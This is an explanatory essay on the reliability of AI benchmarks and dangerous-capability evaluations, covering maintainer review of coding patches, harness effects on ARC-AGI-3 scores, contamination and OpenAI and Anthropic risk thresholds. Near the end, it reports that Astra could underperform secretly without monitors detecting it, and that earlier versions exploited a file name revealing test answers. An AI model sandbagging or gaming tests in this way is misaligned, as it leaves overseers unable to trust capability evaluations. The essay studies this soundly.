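If a developer says that its model can fix real software bugs, the most direct check is to show the fixes to the people who maintain the software. METR did this in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. For each one, the maintainers decided whether to merge it into the project or ask for changes.

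### Patches that maintainers would merge

Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. In round figures close to the study's averages, if 56% of a model's patches pass the tests and the maintainers would merge 21%, then

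adjusted merge rate = 21% / 0.68 ≈ 31%

The average gap between the tests and the maintainers was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction for a grader who rejects 32% of good patches and never accepts a bad one. If the maintainers sometimes accepted bad patches, the true merge rate is lower than the adjusted one. But they may also have accepted some of the human patches more readily because they recognised them as code already in their projects. In that case 68% is too high and the adjusted merge rate is too low.

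OpenAI's audit of flawed tests gives some reason to doubt METR's assumption that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. But METR had maintainers review a small, non-random sample of 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Allowing for errors at that rate barely changed METR's results.

Some of the patches the maintainers rejected didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly passed them. The maintainers rejected others that worked because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests may have been correct that these patches fixed the bug, but a working fix doesn't imply that a maintainer would want the code.

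METR doesn't conclude that the agents can't write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after getting comments. METR also expects that better prompts could solve many of the style problems. The result is strong evidence that a SWE-bench score doesn't measure the share of issues an agent can resolve unaided to a maintainer's satisfaction, but much weaker evidence about what the agent could do with a reviewer's feedback.

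The study also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

### Biology scores and laboratory work

Leading language models outscore experts on some tests of biological knowledge, which has raised concern that they could help novices do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the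 leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
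| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The success rate for the core sequence was 0.79 times as high with language models as without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting even a large effect. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

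Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with language models did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that assistance would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The larger difference in cell culture among regular attenders also calls for some caution, because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

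Part of the problem was that the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, though their step-by-step instructions for cell culture were usable. Both the participants with language models and those without named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, those with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

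The trial therefore doesn't support treating a model's high score on a biology test as evidence that the model greatly increases what novices can do in a laboratory. It doesn't rule out such an increase either, especially for newer models or more experienced users. The trial measured laboratory performance rather than knowledge, but it was far too small to determine whether using a model improves that performance.

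### Testing for memorised answers

A model may pass a benchmark because its training data included the answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Blocking internet access during a run can stop an agent from looking up the answers, but a contaminated model can still reproduce them from its training.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item. GPT-5 had the item's description, original fix and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much new information about the item each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

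All three models could reproduce details of some items. From a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition that programmers had added to Django, a web framework. Given only an item's ID, Gemini recited details of the item's description and the corrected line of code. The Claude example is weaker because the comment and several lines of code that Claude quoted word for word were ones the fix removed. They were already in the project's public code, and an agent working on the item would see them anyway.

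A model that can recall an answer might have solved the item without it. There is better evidence that recall helped on an item whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 items each model could reproduce, or how many points recall added to each model's score.

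To estimate the number of points, an evaluator can compare the original items with altered ones that are equally hard. In the invented date-reading bug, for example, the evaluator might rename the function and make it crash on a different input. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the original items, always passes those, and solves a share a of the others. If its memory is no help on the altered items and it solves a share a of them too, then

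original score = m + (1 − m) × a

m = (original score − altered score) / (1 − altered score)

A model that scores 80% on the original items and 70% on the altered ones would have memorised a third of the originals. The score rises by only 10 points because the model could have solved most of the memorised items anyway. Widespread memorisation may therefore inflate a score only modestly, particularly for a strong model.

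A drop on altered items can have causes other than contamination. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. Some of those models may have memorised the original wording, but others may be sensitive to any change in wording. Either explanation weakens a claim about mathematical reasoning, though only the first is contamination.

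Fresh items, written after a model's training data ended, avoid this confusion but may be harder or easier than the old ones. An older model, trained before either set was public, can serve as a control. If it scores 50% on the old items and 46% on the new ones, the new set is probably about 4 points harder. If a recent model drops from 80% to 66%, the added difficulty would explain about 4 of those 14 points, leaving roughly 10 unexplained. This estimate is rough because the same increase in difficulty may lower different models' scores by different amounts.

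### Inferring abilities from correlated scores

A *factor model* starts from the scores of many models on many tests and looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain the correlations. With two abilities, f₁ and f₂, the score on test i is

scoreᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + errorᵢ

The numbers Lᵢ₁ and Lᵢ₂, called *loadings*, measure how strongly the test depends on each ability. If algebra and geometry scores correlate strongly with each other but weakly with history scores, the fitting procedure tends to give algebra and geometry high loadings on the same factor. The researcher may then call that factor "mathematics", but the name is an interpretation, because the procedure only finds a pattern in the scores.

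With language models, the pattern may come from something as simple as size. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 20% | 30% |
| Small B | 30% | 20% |
| Large A | 70% | 80% |
| Large B | 80% | 70% |

Across all four models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, so a factor model would probably find one general ability. But among models of the same size, the one that is better at mathematics is worse at reading, so the overall correlation comes from differences in size. Training data could also produce such a correlation if some developers use more or better text of every kind. In addition, many public models are variants of the same few originals, so hundreds of them may add little independent evidence. Kearns describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

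That study found a factor behind every test and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it mostly stands in for size, and proposes a *structured capabilities model* that makes two changes to the standard approach. It includes each model's size as an influence on its abilities, and it relates abilities to scores by a logistic curve instead of a straight line. Kearns fitted the alternatives to the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language questions from BIG-Bench Hard:

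| Factor model | Includes size? | Shape | Share of common variation explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Straight line | 72%, 16% |
| Logistic only | No | Logistic | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities | Yes | Logistic | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor in the standard model disappears in both the structured model and the logistic model that leaves size out. The change in the shape of the curve therefore seems to have removed it, although Kearns treats its disappearance in the structured model as evidence that the general ability was an illusion created by size. The three large factors in the structured model also still correlate with size.

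Size explains some of the pattern. The average correlation between the 19 scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. The remaining correlation could come from shared training, a real general ability or both.

The structured model did better than the logistic-only one on two measures that combine fit with a penalty for complexity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. Kearns also compared the structured model's predictions with those of *observational scaling laws*, a rival method that compresses the scores into a few dimensions without allowing for measurement error. For each of 19 sets of questions, both methods used the results of the other models to predict how the best fifth would do. The structured model had the lower error on 12 sets, and its average error was 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant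 (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set.

The structured model is a sensible attempt to separate size from ability, but these results don't establish that its factors are real abilities. Kearns accepts that the data can't show that the factors cause the scores. Showing this would take an experiment on the AI models.

### From the API to the chatbot

Evaluators usually test a model through its API, the connection that other programs use, while most people use it through a chatbot, which adds hidden instructions and other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to the API and chatbot versions of seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They asked each question five times and switched off personalisation. They also switched off web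 search where they could, and asked Gemini not to use it.

Every system scored lower in its chatbot than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The difference was much larger on some tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on a test of whether a model takes the user's side regardless of the facts.

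The average also hides differences in the other direction. For the five systems whose hidden instructions had circulated publicly, the typical gap, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points. Adding those instructions to the API requests reduced it only to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness setting didn't significantly affect accuracy in any test, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one. An outside evaluator therefore can't easily make the API behave like the product.

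The study's main weakness is that Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that a chatbot and its API ran the same version of the model. If a company serves a cheaper version in its chatbot, some of the gap between their scores comes from the model rather than the software around it. That matters to anyone trying to explain the gap, but hardly at all to chatbot users, who get the lower-scoring system either way.

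### When rankings hold and scores don't

According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are badly broken but can be repaired. He has also studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. For example, if a test inflates every model's score by 20 points, the best model still scores highest.

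*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests from scientists, shows that judges can agree on the order of scores while disagreeing on their level. Three language model judges put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect, but their average scores differed by a full point. Two of the nine models reached 8 on the scoring scale according to two of the judges, but none did according to the third. A buyer could therefore use any of the judges to pick the best model, but would need to find out which judge matches the experts before using one to check whether a model scores at least 8.

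Model rankings can also hold on a different kind of task. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared how 12 models ranked on a benchmark about changes to companies with how well they forecast the effects of real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, and in 89% of pairs the model that scored higher on the benchmark was also the better forecaster. But the interval of 0.50 to 0.92 is also consistent with much weaker agreement. The same five models led both rankings, though Sonnet fell from second to fifth because the models in the middle of the real-world ranking had almost the same scores.

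Wang and colleagues also found that rankings are less consistent when scores are close. The average rank correlation between API and chatbot scores was 0.52, but it was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where they ranged only from about 92% to 96%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) reports a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, where the gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten are smaller than the errors in the tests. People argue most about the rankings of the leading models, but these are the least dependable because the scores are so close.

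Large gaps don't protect a ranking if the two measures reward different things. METR converted its results into time horizons, using first the tests and then the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
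| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first either way, but GPT-5 drops from second to a tie for last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Still, the drop is consistent with METR's finding that GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on code quality, which the tests don't measure.

Benchmarks of the same skill can rank the same entries differently. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether agents can make code run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared the eight entries that appear on both leaderboards and found that the leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite order. Two random rankings would differ on about 14 pairs. Different scoring rules explained only part of the mismatch.

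Differences in preparation may explain some disagreements of this kind. A model trained on questions like those in a benchmark has an advantage there, even if it never saw the actual questions. To reduce this advantage, researchers can give every model the same practice before the test, a method called *train-before-test*. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this without separate training data and found that the rankings on two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more alike. The new ranking is probably a better guide to which model has the most potential. Someone who plans to use a model without further training may still prefer the original ranking, because it reflects how the models perform without the extra practice.

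A benchmark that ranks different models correctly may still be a poor guide to small changes in one product. If a team rewrites its chatbot's instructions and the score rises by 2 points, the team wants to know whether users will be better off. Schultzberg argues that the only way to find out is to check whether past changes that raised the score also improved results for users. Noise makes this relationship look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, score changes really explain 60% of the variation in user results, but appear to explain only 24% because both measurements are imprecise. But the relationship was also weak in data on 183 past changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, where both measurements were precise. Schultzberg's decision rule would have sent every one of those changes to a live trial with users.

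## From scores to published findings and risk thresholds

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort in each. The model, the hidden games and the scoring rule stayed the same, but the scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
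| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI reported the 99.9% in its launch announcement. ARC Prize now lists the results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and labels each one.

### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

The harness sends the model a new request for each move in a game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. If it works out on move 20 that a blue block opens the yellow doors but doesn't write this down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

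OpenAI had argued for these features five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was already developing Astra by then, but it had at least publicly supported the features before it published Astra's score. It also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so they are not specific to one benchmark.

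The 62.7% score is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models in the same harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and Astra did not. But the score doesn't show that Astra can't learn the remaining games, because it learned nearly all of them when it could keep its reasoning.

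The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra and OpenAI's context management together can learn almost any game of this kind from scratch, usually in fewer moves than the median person. The adapter seems the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

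Neither figure supports the most widespread comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The closest available match for the 99.9% is Sol's 38.3%, but that score comes from the easier public games. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the launch that Claude Fable 5, which he considers Astra's main competitor, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result.

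The comparison also depends on which humans set the baseline. The usual human baseline is 100%, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% on those games would be 40 points below the usual baseline but 12 points above the average tester.

Reasoning effort had much less influence than the harness. The adapter scored best at "high" effort, but its average over all six effort settings was 98.3%, so picking the best one added less than 2 points. In the standard harness, the score varied by 45 points with effort, and more effort didn't always raise it. Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

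### How far harnesses and providers move other scores

These two harnesses differ more than most, but smaller effects of the same kind are common. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the prompt and temperature mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, a simpler test. Average scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could arise by chance with 198 questions.

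Epoch recommends using one standard harness to compare models, and products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. Tuning the harness to each model can bring out more of the model's ability, but the evaluator may end up tuning the harness to the benchmark.

The API used to run a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on τ-bench from using its own API instead of the common standard. Epoch AI has used OpenAI's older API for its evaluations, so some of its scores may be slightly lower than OpenAI's.

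With open models, the evaluator must also choose a *provider*, a company that runs the model on its servers. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others had lower limits on answer length than they advertised. Epoch reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss never got through to Amazon, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

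Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. If 10% of requests still fail and the model answers 80% of the others correctly, its score drops from 80% to 72%. For its public results, Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain, so these differences overstate how much the provider affects scores on its leaderboard. But similar differences could appear in a quick evaluation during a new model's first week, when Epoch found providers least reliable.

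Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks they can't run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that scores 70% on 477 items has passed about 334 of them. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

The number of attempts can change a headline result even more. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on ten long hacking tasks before its release. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A developer or a critic could truthfully publish either figure.

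### Why failures are hard to interpret

Developers also use scores to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A failure is weaker evidence about a model's capability than a success, so a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the elicitation was good.

Too few attempts can be enough to hide a skill. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at a task:

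chance of no success in 5 attempts = 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

chance of at least one success in 200 attempts = 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

An evaluator who tries a task five times will probably conclude that the model can't do it, even though an attacker who can make 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model might do with better prompts, further training or longer runs. For biology, OpenAI also reports an upper bound, by counting every refusal as a success. Four tests inform its decision on whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, which is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework:

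| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The thresholds are based on how human experts performed. The tacit knowledge test, which covers skills that people normally learn in the lab, is the only one where the treatment of refusals decides whether Astra passes. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and the higher score implies that it declined to fully answer 16. Excluding those 16 gives 38/44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

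OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because three of the four results are above their thresholds. But when safety training makes a model refuse more, the upper bound rises even if the model's knowledge stays the same. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps on these tests to safety training.

A better approach is to test a *helpful-only* version of the model, which has not learned to refuse. OpenAI did this for the next level up, "Critical", which concerns help for experts with novel threats. Even then, a low score can be hard to interpret. On one older test, the model had to find proteins that bind to a target. Both versions of Astra scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Each question listed five candidates without specifying how many were true binders, and only one was. If a correct answer meant naming that one and no others, picking one at random would have scored about 20%.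 The zero therefore probably reflects how Astra approached the question more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model found a file setting whose name revealed that there was only one binder.

A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to underperform secretly, it could do so without their monitors detecting it. A clean monitoring record is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model failed because it lacked the ability, though this result is not evidence that Astra held back in the other tests.

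### OpenAI's Critical designation for Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra's release began two days later.

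Much of the evidence between those dates came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The grader gives full credit if any of five attempts takes complete control of the program. OpenAI suspects that training data inflated the result. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

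The benchmark measures whether a model can exploit known flaws, mostly in a test environment. For a test closer to the definition, OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 copies working on parts of the problem. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, which Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat. On the operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

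Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is weak evidence of inability, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also tested without public internet access. The failures in Irregular's tests therefore don't disprove the successes in OpenAI's, although they suggest that successful attacks on fully hardened targets are not yet routine.

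OpenAI still had to decide whether these results amounted to "many" hardened systems. The expert tests cover two targets, which OpenAI has not named because they may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't judge how well protected they were. OpenAI made the designation itself, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The company had some reason to avoid the designation, which brought delays and restrictions, but the designation also advertises how capable the model is.

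The designation describes the model with most of its restrictions removed. In its normal configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for people who defend computer systems.

### Anthropic's findings for Claude Opus 5

In two of its findings for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model lacks a capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic considers whether a model could replace expert researchers or substantially speed them up. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

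Anthropic found the model about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and below its threshold for a dramatic speed-up of AI progress. Test scores can inform these conclusions, but no score corresponds to replacing a research scientist, so Anthropic's own staff have to judge that. They know the work better than any outsider, but they have a stake in the answer because the model would be replacing them.

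Comparing a new model with an older one can help, provided the comparison covers the relevant skill, because a model's dangerous skills may not match its overall capability. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the model is weaker at hacking and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If so, a model with the same overall ability but different training could be considerably more dangerous.

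*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* questions the tests behind a similar finding for this later model. It points out that Anthropic's newest automated CB-2 test, on designing RNA sequences, dates from May 2026, and recommends new tests developed with outside groups, more tests with human participants and independent risk assessments. These requests are reasonable because "not CB-2" means that the model lacks a capability, and showing this requires the strongest elicitation.

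Anthropic has also moved away from strict pass-or-fail thresholds. Since February 2026, its policy has put more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to a summary of its Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*. A model no longer counts as safe just because it falls one point short of a threshold, but the decision is harder for outsiders to predict or check. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one of its risk judgements to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. Incidents can therefore change a published finding even if capability scores stay the same.

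### "Cannot rule out" as a precaution

On 7 August, without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Anthropic had taken the same approach a year earlier. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons, so it released the model under stronger safeguards, which it called ASL-3.

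The case for this rule depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the expected loss from treating a dangerous model as safe, and C the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If missing a danger would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger is above about 2%. A developer who waits until it is 95% sure is treating a missed danger as only a nineteenth as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that weighting for weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

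Waiting for proof also rewards poor testing. A developer that tries five times and finds nothing can release its model, while a more careful competitor that tries 200 times and finds the capability has to hold its model back. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the careless developer has to add safeguards until it runs better tests.

The precautionary rule has weaknesses. Once models get near-perfect scores on the available tests, a developer can rule out little, and "cannot rule out" then reflects the limits of the tests more than the model's capability. Safeguards also get in the way of useful work, as Astra's 2.4% shows for defenders who need to prove that a flaw is real. Readers may also take "cannot rule out" to mean that the model has the capability.

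These are good reasons to treat the rule as temporary and keep testing. OpenAI took 25 days to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite finding. If it had waited for that finding before acting, Astra's stricter controls would have started more than three weeks later.

### What published results should include

Much of the trouble with the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been avoided if everyone who quoted them had named the harness. An audit trail for a leaderboard would also record the model version, the exact code, the settings, any dropped tasks and every later correction. Epoch AI publishes the definitions of several of its tests and has said it plans to link each run to the exact version of its code. Linking runs to code versions matters because Epoch significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not mean a better model. OpenAI's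 change log for Astra's system card records, for example, that the company corrected Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September because it had set up the earlier test wrongly.

Publishing results under two rules is often cheap because an evaluator can regrade the same transcripts. OpenAI does this for refusals in its biology tests, and METR did it for cheating. Testing with ARC Prize's two harnesses is more expensive because each needs its own runs, which cost about $26,000 and $19,000 at Astra's best settings.

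Releasing transcripts would let outsiders apply any rule they liked. Epoch has published the data from its provider tests, and ARC Prize shows replays of Astra's games. But transcripts of private tests reveal the questions, and future models may then be trained on them. Even ARC Prize lacks a complete record of the 99.9% runs, because OpenAI doesn't let it see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

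For dangerous-capability tests, a reporting standard could require developers to state which version of the model they tested, what tools and how many attempts it had, how they counted refusals, how experts performed, and who made the final decision. OpenAI's biology results cover much of this. The standard should also require developers to fix each threshold before they see the score. OpenAI set the thresholds for its three newest biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes them as preliminary and expects to change them.

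No standard could make everything public. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal because some details would help attackers, and it shows its biological attack scenarios only to selected outside reviewers. Such reviewers can check evidence that the public can't see, but their conclusions are more credible if the developer can't veto what they publish. OpenAI had that power over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some details need to stay secret only for a time. Once the makers of the browser and the operating system have fixed the flaws Astra found, OpenAI could name both products and let other experts judge how well protected they were.
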